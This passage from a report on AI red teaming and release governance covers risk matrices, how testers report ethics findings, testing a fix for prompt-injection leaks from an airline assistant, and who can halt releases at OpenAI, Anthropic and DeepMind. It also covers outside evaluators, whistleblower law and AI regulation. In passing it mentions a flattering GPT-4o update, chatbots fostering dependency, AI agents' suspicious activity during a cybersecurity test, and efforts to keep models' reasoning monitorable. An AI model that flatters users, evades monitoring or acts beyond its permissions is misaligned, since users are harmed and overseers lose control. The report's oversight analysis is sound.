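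An invented matrix shows how this can happen. It rates a risk "medium" if its probability is above 50% or its cost is above $500,000, and "low" otherwise. A 15% chance of losing $600,000 is medium, and a 35% chance of losing $400,000 is low, but the average loss is $90,000 for the first and $140,000 for the second. Suppose that for every risk on the list, the probability and the cost in millions of dollars add up to 0.75, as they do for these two. Every low risk then has a higher average loss than every medium one, so the matrix gets every comparison between the two ratings wrong, while guessing would get half of them right on average.

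A company may reasonably look beyond the average loss and worry more about a disaster than about many small losses. But it should make that choice openly instead of leaving it to whoever drew the grid.

Cox also found that different people can give the same risk opposite ratings. The airline's leak is "unlikely" if likelihood means the chance that one attack succeeds, and "almost certain" if it means the chance of at least one disclosure in a month. A matrix has to include its definition of likelihood.

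The best experimental evidence on how people read these grids comes from *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021), which reports two experiments in which 2,699 members of the British public were given information about invented flood risks. In the first, people who saw a standard matrix answered an average of 7.6 out of 18 comparison questions correctly, compared with 7.2 for people who read a short text. The difference was too small to rule out chance.

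Each step on the matrix stood for a fivefold increase, but the usual labels, 1 to 5, made the steps look equal. When the Winton Centre, the Cambridge research group that ran the experiments, changed the labels to 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 in the second experiment, the average score rose from 7.6 to 10.4. The group also found that color biased people's decisions, because people preferred to move a risk from one color to another. Highly numerate people were the most likely to do this.

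The participants were not managers and had no launch to protect, so the results may not fully apply to managers who do. But a matrix is probably best used to start a discussion about priorities, with the numbers for each serious risk written beside it.

### Ethics findings and unease

Some findings show that a failure can happen but not how often, such as a single conversation in which the assistant encourages a grieving customer to give up. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red teaming is valuable because it produces examples like this, even without any measurement. The testers should report the conversation in full, explain how they produced it and not invent a percentage.

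If there is time, specialists can judge a larger set of conversations. Suppose testers play a bereaved customer 40 times, and five crisis counselors read the replies separately. The testers could report that nine replies were considered harmful by at least three counselors, and four of those by all five. This shows which replies are clearly bad and which depend on judgment, while an average harm score of 2.3 out of 5 would not. The testers should also include the definition of "harmful" they gave the counselors and explain that the 40 conversations were deliberately difficult, so nine out of 40 is not an estimate of what real customers will experience.

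Sometimes an expert has only a feeling that something is wrong, like the testers who thought GPT-4o seemed slightly off before the April 2025 update. The feeling still belongs in the report, with whatever details the expert can give. For example:

> Two of our three counselors think the assistant becomes too affectionate in long conversations. Both noticed it after about 30 messages, and we attach the passages that worried them. We don't know how common this is or whether it harms anyone. Comparing 50 long conversations from the new version with ones from the current version would take two days. If the new version more often discourages users from talking to friends, we will recommend a delay.

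This gives the manager something to decide without exaggerating the evidence. A company can also agree in advance to open a short investigation whenever two specialists raise a warning, so that they don't have to prove a problem exists before anyone looks for it.

### Business language and its limits

Reports that cover only ethics may get little attention. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an organization with a well-structured process for responsible AI (RAI). In the project meetings that its governance team attended, RAI came up only once, in passing, and staff treated it as a small risk compared with client deadlines. When researchers asked one data scientist about possible concerns, the immediate answer was "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". The study proposes using memorable stories of harm to interest such people.

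Warnings about bad publicity seem to persuade decision-makers more than appeals to principle. Everyone Wang and colleagues interviewed mentioned fear of bad publicity as a major motive, and one said the most effective argument was to point to other companies' failures. Several keep lists of such failures to use in these arguments. All the interviewees had worked at companies where AI raised ethical concerns and knew how those companies set priorities, but they described what they thought had worked, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of different arguments. A vivid story can also make a rare harm seem common, so testers should include their best estimate of how often the harm occurs.

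Red teamers often lack the information to make a business argument. *Tactics of Soft Resistance in User Experience Professionals' Values Work* reports interviews with staff at large US technology companies who study how people use products and try to change their companies' values from within. Ren and colleagues note that these staff can use research on users to turn an ethical concern into a business one, but red teamers rarely have contact with users. One red teamer in their study was responsible for a quarter of a list of banned keywords and had no broader goal to discuss. Another had access to a user survey in which older people who had received false information from an AI system were unlikely to trust it again. Such a finding interests managers who care about older people as well as those who care about sales.

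A business argument leaves out harms that don't cost the company money. If the airline's testers warn only about fines, an executive may calculate that the likely fine is smaller than the profit from launching on time, and by that argument would be right to launch. The testers should therefore describe the harm to customers first, then the cost to the company, and should not lower the severity rating because the cost is low.

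Milder words can also weaken a warning. A product manager who worked on an educational product for schoolchildren told Ren and colleagues that the team usually called misleading content "not good" instead of "harmful". The manager sensibly wanted red teamers to look for subtle problems as well as obvious ones. But an executive who reads that an answer is "not good" may not realize that it could mislead a child.

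Testers can also lose influence by objecting too often. Practitioners interviewed by Rakova and colleagues relied on personal relationships to get responsible AI work done, and some hoped for a culture in which people no longer feared being seen as a roadblock. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff depend more on influence than on formal authority. If a red team calls all 30 of its findings critical, managers cannot tell which ones matter and may start to ignore the label. Majumdar and colleagues point out that a company doesn't need to address every risk its red team identifies. Sinha and colleagues say that a red team should demonstrate a flaw and make a fair case for the risk it poses, and that the host organization should work with the team on a fix.

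A tester who keeps quiet to protect a good relationship may hold back an important warning. Severity levels agreed before testing help prevent this. The tester can report everything and recommend a delay only when a finding meets the agreed conditions, so the recommendation depends less on the tester's willingness to risk conflict. If a new kind of danger doesn't fit any of the levels, the tester should say so and explain why it still justifies a delay.

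### Testing the fix

After the engineers change the booking system, the testers should repeat the attacks that worked, then the full set. They should also check for new problems, such as customers who mistype their booking number and can no longer get help.

If the same 400 attacks produced no leaks, that would be strong evidence that the fix had some effect, since the old version would have had only about a 0.2% chance of that result. But it would not show that the airline had met its release condition, because the leak rate could still be about 0.75%, or 150 disclosures a month. To show by attacks alone that the rate is below 0.05%, or ten disclosures a month, the testers would need about 6,000 attacks without a leak.

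This is another reason to put the check in the booking system. Engineers can inspect the code and test whether the system ever sends a record without a matching number. If the only fix were a new instruction to the model, the airline would have to rely on thousands of test attacks to judge whether it worked.

Some flaws have no complete fix. After one prompt injection is blocked, for example, many others may still work. Sinha and colleagues recommend reporting the general weakness separately from each specific attack, so that a manager doesn't think that blocking one attack has fixed the weakness. They also recommend adding protections around the model instead of assuming that it will become secure.

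If the weakness is in the underlying model, the airline should tell the developer, because other companies' products may have it too. Sinha and colleagues describe researchers who found a way to extract a model's training data and reported it to OpenAI, which fixed the flaw. Google later released models with the same weakness.

### Recording the decision

Suppose the fix passes its tests. A stranger who has both a customer's email address and booking number can still see the booking, and the airline has to decide whether to accept that. A risk acceptance puts the decision and the name of the person responsible in writing. It could read:

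> On March 3, the head of digital services accepted the risk that a stranger who has a customer's email address and booking number can see the booking. The red team expects fewer than 10 cases a month. It recommended that the airline also send a code to the customer's phone. The head of digital services declined because many customers have no mobile service abroad. The acceptance ends on June 3, or sooner if the airline changes the model or finds more than 10 cases in a month.

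The person who signs off on a risk should have the power to delay the launch or pay for a fix. Otherwise, the signature only records who will take the blame. A tester who still disagrees with the decision should add their reasons to the record before taking the matter further.

Some companies may prefer not to write any of this down. One person told Wang and colleagues that even a weak lawsuit could force a company to hand over embarrassing documents. This is a real drawback, but a company without records will find it hard to show that it took a risk seriously, or to learn whether its earlier estimates were right. If the airline expected fewer than 10 cases a month and finds 40, it needs a record of the original estimate to notice that its testing missed something.

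The end date matters because products change. The airline may accept a small risk while the assistant can only read bookings, then later let it cancel them. A stranger could then use the same flaw to strand a customer abroad, which is a risk nobody agreed to.

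## Who can stop a release, and what protects a tester who objects?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, safety staff mostly advise on releases and executives decide. Each company's board sits above the executives and can sometimes step in.

### Who decides at the large developers?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of the company's safety leaders, reviews test results and safeguards for models that could cause severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the group can recommend a release, more testing or stronger protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in April 2025 that the group's leaders serve one-year terms. Rotation brings in fresh views, but a group leader who opposes a launch may soon be working for the people who wanted it.

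OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules, requires it to document why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what could undermine that judgment. A tester who disagreed at the time can later check whether any of that has happened.

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can demand safety measures and even halt a release, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. When California and Delaware allowed the restructuring, they required directors to consider only the company's mission, not investors' returns, in decisions about safety. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a court case that it had twice formally asked for a delay. He said its requests for more information had also held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back when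 it used its authority.

This testimony is good evidence that people outside OpenAI's management can slow a release. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why, so it is hard to tell whether the committee has ever blocked a release that executives badly wanted. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. As of September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

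The committee also has to hear about a problem before it can act. On June 27, 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the company's safety framework. In-house experts write a report on the risks, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The two officials then decide whether the report is adequate and whether to go ahead with the release. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them.

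Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, normally learn of the decision afterwards. But they have to approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models create much of the risk anyway. This exception is sensible because a company in a race will be especially tempted by that argument. However, the reports come out every three to six months, not with every release.

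Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 requires one or more internal councils to approve the company's response when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability. It names councils for AGI safety, for responsibility and safety, and for trust and compliance. These councils have more power than advisers would, but they are still part of the company whose product they review.

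These policies mainly cover catastrophic risks. A tester who thinks a chatbot flatters its users or makes them dependent on it usually has to object through the ordinary launch process, which may have no committee to appeal to.

### Who decides at a company that builds on a model?

At a company like the airline, the manager responsible for the product usually decides when to release it, after security, privacy and legal staff have reviewed it. Ahlawat and colleagues found that some companies also let ethics reviewers insist on changes. The developer of the underlying model can cut off a customer that breaks its rules, but is unlikely to know that an airline's red team has objected to a launch.

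In a small company, the person who decides whether to launch may also be the tester's boss and have a bonus that depends on the launch date. The airline could therefore name someone outside the product team, such as its chief risk officer, to settle disagreements. A tester who objects would first ask the head of the product to reconsider, then go to the risk officer, and finally to a board committee. Each should have a deadline to answer, such as two working days, and the disputed feature should stay off in the meantime, since it may otherwise launch before anyone answers.

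### Should testers advise, hold a veto or leave the decision to an independent body?

The best argument for letting testers only advise is that the person accountable for the product should decide which risks to accept. The head of the airline's digital services can weigh the harm from a leak against the cost of delay, pay for a repair and answer for the result. If the red team made the decision, engineers might treat safety as the red team's job. Testers may also raise a vague worry more freely if doing so does not automatically stop the launch.

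This arrangement is weak because advice is easy to ignore, and the person formally responsible for the risk may bear little of the harm. In the earlier invented example of two rivals, waiting cost a company $20 million if its rival shipped, while a failure cost the company $100 million and everyone, including the company, a total of $1 billion. A manager who counts only the company's losses will wait if testing lowers the chance of failure by more than 20 percentage points, but for one who counts everyone's losses, the threshold is two points. Testing lowered the chance by six points, so the first manager ships and the second waits.

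A tester's veto prevents managers from ignoring a serious finding just because it arrives at a bad time. It also gives them a reason to involve testers early, so that they don't discover an objection the day before launch. But a tester who gets the blame for a failure and loses nothing from a delay might hold up a product to reduce risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Managers who fear a veto may also show testers less, or appoint testers who rarely object.

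An independent body can weigh the harm to outsiders without a launch bonus at stake or the fear of being blamed for every failure. It makes most sense when a mistake could hurt many people who never chose to use the product. But its members may be slow, know little about the system and depend on the company for information. DORA found that outside approval boards slowed software teams without visibly reducing failures, which is a reason not to send every new line of instructions to such a body.

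A company can combine the three. The airline's testers could advise on most findings, but pause a release for five days when a finding meets the conditions for "critical" that everyone agreed on beforehand. Only an executive above the product team could end the pause early, and would have to explain why in writing. This gives testers time but not the final decision, and makes it a little harder to overrule a warning. The case for an independent body that can block a release is much stronger when a developer's model might help someone build a biological weapon.

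Formal powers matter when leaders and testers disagree, but leaders can stop a launch without any of these arrangements. For example, OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 over safety concerns, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

### What does a confidentiality agreement compromise?

External evaluators don't depend on the developer for a salary, but a confidentiality agreement can limit what they publish. METR's June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, needed OpenAI's approval.

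METR considers it reasonable for a developer to check a report for trade secrets. It had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would review the report for this purpose, not to approve its conclusions about safety. METR says the review did not change the report's conclusions or tone. It was also free to publish any part of the work that relied only on information that had become public.

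METR pointed out that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information. It therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It still thought the work was worth doing because evaluators and developers could try out methods before setting up a more formal system.

This is a fair account, and it means readers can trust what METR published more than they can trust the absence of a warning. An evaluator under such an agreement may say nothing because it found nothing serious or because it could not publish what it found.

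The contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require written approval for publications and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. An evaluator who thinks a model is too dangerous to release therefore can't tell the public before launch unless OpenAI agrees. OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on the results, and that some evaluators decline payment. That removes one conflict of interest, but a developer can still choose not to invite a critical evaluator back.

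### Evaluators inside the company

In autumn 2026 both companies gave outsiders more access. Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had started work, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's terms at OpenAI. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR's terms.

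| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | Six | Six, for four months |
| **Access** | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model designs | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| **Publication** | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
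| **Right to complain** | METR can publicly dispute a redaction | Apollo can explain how redactions and other limits affected its work |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally vouches for it. If OpenAI refuses to vouch for it, Apollo can say so, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the organization's right to describe these limits essential. The right is valuable because it at least lets readers see where evidence is missing.

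Employees often know about problems that no document mentions, so control over interviews may matter more than redactions. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team also has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

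Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what evaluators examine. Mother Jones' parent organization has sued OpenAI, but the criticism is reasonable. Management at both OpenAI and Anthropic also chooses the evaluators. Anthropic partly addresses this in formal reviews of its risk reports, where the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. These reviewers publish opinions, but the policy gives them no power over a release.

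### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers check designs on its behalf. Boeing employees in this role had legal authority to withhold an approval, which most AI red teamers lack, but Boeing still paid them and managed their careers.

After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a US House committee published figures from Boeing's 2016 internal survey of these employees. Of those who responded, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

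The survey suggests that formal authority is not enough to protect a tester whose managers want a different answer. The Chinese red teamers whose managers hinted that they should let the defenders win had even less protection. The survey doesn't show that anyone approved an unsafe part because of pressure, and respondents may have interpreted "undue" differently.

In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the appointment of such representatives and made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with their work. An AI company could copy part of this by letting a board committee, rather than the head of a product, appoint and dismiss the red team's leader. METR's staff at Anthropic are better protected than Boeing's representatives because Anthropic can't fire them, but Anthropic could stop working with METR.

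### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had pushed the company to keep its models' written reasoning readable so that people could monitor it. Korbak had also been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

The dispute began after a news site reported in September that Astra used a new technique that made its thinking less visible. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher who had worked on the METR investigation. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, company investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal.

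OpenAI says its investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described publicly, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

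The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak, who said OpenAI told him only verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he had permission to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it first.

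Wang said OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who leaks its model designs, and may have legal reasons not to publish its evidence. But OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, and they say they never received a written explanation. Their main disputes were about model designs and outside access, so the case isn't a simple example of testers losing their jobs for opposing a launch.

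The effect on colleagues depends only partly on who is right. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. The researchers wrote to OpenAI's board and safety bodies asking for clear rules on how employees may work with outside organizations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, considers those rules a key early test of the company's promises. Clear rules would also help OpenAI, because employees who know the limits are less likely to cross them accidentally.

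### Anonymous reports

A tester who doesn't trust a manager may be able to report a problem anonymously. At Anthropic, staff can report a possible breach of the safety policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the possible recipients must include a board member. The company promises to investigate, protect the reporter from retaliation and give the board a summary every quarter. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly.

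These promises cover breaches of the policy, so they may not help a tester who thinks a release is reckless even though it follows every rule. Anonymity also offers less protection in a small team. If only four people have seen a test result, a manager who reads an anonymous complaint about it knows it probably came from one of them. Anthropic reduces this problem for its risk reports by showing the full version to at least 200 employees, any of whom could object.

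OpenAI expanded its policy on raising concerns in January 2026. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers, called it the most comprehensive at any leading AI company in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The dismissals came about eight months later. Whatever the reason for them, employees will probably judge the policy more by what happens to people who speak up than by its wording.

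### What does the law protect?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some employees at developers of the most advanced AI models a legal right to report danger. It protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable grounds to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or has violated SB 53.

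Large developers also have to provide an anonymous reporting channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on any investigation. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report. This burden matters because a company can usually find another reason to dismiss someone.

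The law defines catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that encourages one user at a time to stop taking medication would probably not qualify. The law also does not cover the airline, or outside evaluators and contract red teamers, who are not employees.

An employee's protection may also depend on which promise the company breaks. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy SB 53, so an employee who reports a breach of it is probably reporting a breach of the law. Not For Private Gain argues that this framework is weaker than the older Preparedness Framework. For example, under the newer document OpenAI "may" seek outside testing. An employee who reports a broken promise that appears only in the older framework may have less protection.

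SB 53 does not list journalists or outside safety groups as recipients. Even if the three researchers' account is correct, the law would not obviously have protected their conversations with METR or Greenblatt. It might have protected warnings they gave inside OpenAI, if those described a serious enough danger.

A tester at the airline would have to rely on more general laws. California protects employees of any company who report to the government or a supervisor what they reasonably believe is illegal. That would probably cover a tester who reports that the assistant is exposing customers' personal data in violation of privacy law. It may not cover one who objects that the assistant is cruel to grieving customers, because the cruelty may be legal.

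## Can company policy, shared standards or law reduce the pressure to release early?

A law that protects testers who object doesn't give them more time to test. A company is more likely to give testers that time if its rivals have to do the same and outsiders can check that they do.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

A competitor clause is a passage in a safety framework that makes a company's commitments depend on what its rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI added one to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, on four conditions:

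- It rigorously confirms that the risks have actually changed.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It judges that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The promise to stay more protective than the rival prevents two companies from endlessly lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because they can't each be more careful than the other. But the least careful company still sets the minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 60%, OpenAI could drop to 61% and still be more protective.

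The limit on overall risk should rule out such a large drop, but it gets weaker as rivals become more careless. If anyone can already get help with an attack from a rival's model, a second careless model adds less danger. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and the only one outsiders can easily check is whether it made a public announcement.

The clause covers safeguards rather than release dates, but lowering the requirements also reduces the time a developer needs to show it has met them. It lets OpenAI lower its requirements when a rival is careless, but does not commit the company to match a rival that takes longer to be careful. In the earlier example of two companies with rival products, each would have gained from a binding promise to wait if the other did.

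### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In May 2025 Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. It gave up this commitment in February 2026.

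Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

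The company also said that governments had acted slowly and that it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, a RAND report had described the highest level of security against model theft as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's latest published version of the policy, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. Instead of the promise to pause, it contains regular risk reports, a public roadmap of safety goals and commitments tied to competitors.

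The roadmap goals are not binding, but a dated goal gives safety staff a deadline to weigh against a launch date when they ask for people and money. One goal was to build a method of attacking Anthropic's chemical and biological safeguards that found at least as much as all the participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal, made the comparison and judged the result itself.

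The commitments tied to competitors apply in three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Match or exceed their protection, and delay until it does |
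| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Anthropic's promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which roughly means ones that could replace its researchers or make AI progress twice as fast. They also don't require a delay in what is probably the most likely situation, where several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. However, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause even in cases the commitments don't cover.

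### Does it help to pause alone?

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the total risk depends on every developer. If careful companies stop while others continue, it says, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful companies lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that a company that stays in front to set a good example also encourages others to race. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he values its example less than the company does. Every developer can also make the same argument for staying in front. If they all do, none of them stops, and each can truthfully say that the others are still racing.

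The old promise could also have reassured rivals, and in the model by Choi and colleagues, such assurance sometimes leads both companies to wait. But a promise that Anthropic expected to break under pressure would not have been very believable, and admitting this was more honest than keeping the promise on paper.

The argument against pausing alone is much weaker for ordinary failures. A developer that spends two more weeks testing whether its chatbot encourages delusions protects its own users, whatever its rivals do. Some customers may leave for a less careful company during those two weeks, but most probably won't.

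Anthropic has since slowed down on its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30, 2026 that it had paused the general release of new frontier models (the most advanced ones) and delayed early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, and Amodei called the delays costly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the extra time helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

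This is good evidence that a leading company can withstand a delay of about six weeks and use it well. It is weaker evidence about a year-long pause, during which rivals could get far ahead. Anthropic can also end its delay whenever it likes, though it has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

### Assessment without a release date

Anthropic's periodic risk reports aren't tied to a release. Each one covers all the models available to the public on a given date and some that only employees use. If a tester gets a strange result, they can spend two weeks investigating it without holding up a launch, so managers have less reason to rush them.

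Regular tests and reports also have deadlines. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round three days late because its teams were improving their methods, and said the extra days produced better tests. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. When outside experts formally review a risk report, Anthropic now asks them to comment within 30 days, which is about the same as the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice.

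METR's Frontier Risk Report (2026) also covers a period instead of a single product. METR looked at the AI agents several developers were using internally, so it could consider risks that exist before any release.

Evaluators who work inside a company can learn more, because they see training as well as the finished model. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls them the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, which nobody could have learned by testing one finished model for a week. The evaluators still don't have an employee's full access, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to the companies' trade secrets.

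Periodic assessment can easily miss a problem with a particular release. Anthropic releases models so often that a single report could cover several generations. A report published three months after OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update could have explained the mistake but not prevented it. Anthropic's reports would not normally cover flattery, because they deal only with catastrophic risks.

Anthropic partly fills the gap by promising a separate analysis whenever it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed, but the company decides what counts as significant. For a model that only employees use, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks.

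Outside reviews can also arrive late. On October 20 METR published its review of Anthropic's claim that the risk from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A developer therefore needs tests before each release, but it can leave the questions that take longest to answer for a periodic review.

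### What do the laws require before a release?

The table compares the main rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Before a release | Time for testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and Code of Practice** | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Developers evaluate the riskiest general-purpose models; those that signed the Code also report to the EU's AI Office | The Code recommends at least 20 business days for most evaluations |
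| **California's SB 53** | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a safety framework and a summary of their risk assessments | No minimum |
| **New York's RAISE Act** | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Similar to California | No minimum |
| **US government access** | Voluntary, since June 2026 | Developers give the government early access | Up to 30 days, for government testers |

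The EU's AI Act comes closest to protecting testing time. It applies to any developer that sells in Europe, including American and Chinese ones. It requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including by having testers attack them. It presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

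The Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta declined in July 2025, so it must comply with the Act but not with the recommended 20 days for outside testers. Even after Anthropic signed, the UK AI Security Institute had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The Commission could not fine model developers until August, so releases since then are a better test of the Code. Developers don't need the AI Office's approval to release a model, and they can release it in the United States first and finish their European paperwork later.

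California's law makes developers disclose more about their testing but doesn't make them test for longer. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. These developers must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but not how much time the evaluators had. Publishing the dates of each testing window would take little effort, and requiring it would let customers and rivals see which developers are cutting testing short.

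The law also requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, such as the one OpenAI (2026) released in May. But a company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about 16 minutes of Anthropic's average revenue in the first half of 2026. SB 53's whistleblower protections may discourage violations more than its fines do.

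New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The US government's access to new models began with a presidential order in June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the order as a voluntary regime for examining models before release. The testing period is at most 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days. The full period is long enough to meet the EU Code's recommendation, but it goes to government testers, not to the company's red team or outside evaluators.

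The arrangement is also less voluntary than it sounds. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that developers now need a license in practice. A license can reduce the pressure to release early if every developer needs one on the same terms. But while Anthropic's two models were off the market, its rivals kept selling theirs. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't check whether it treats companies alike.

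### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, work with an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

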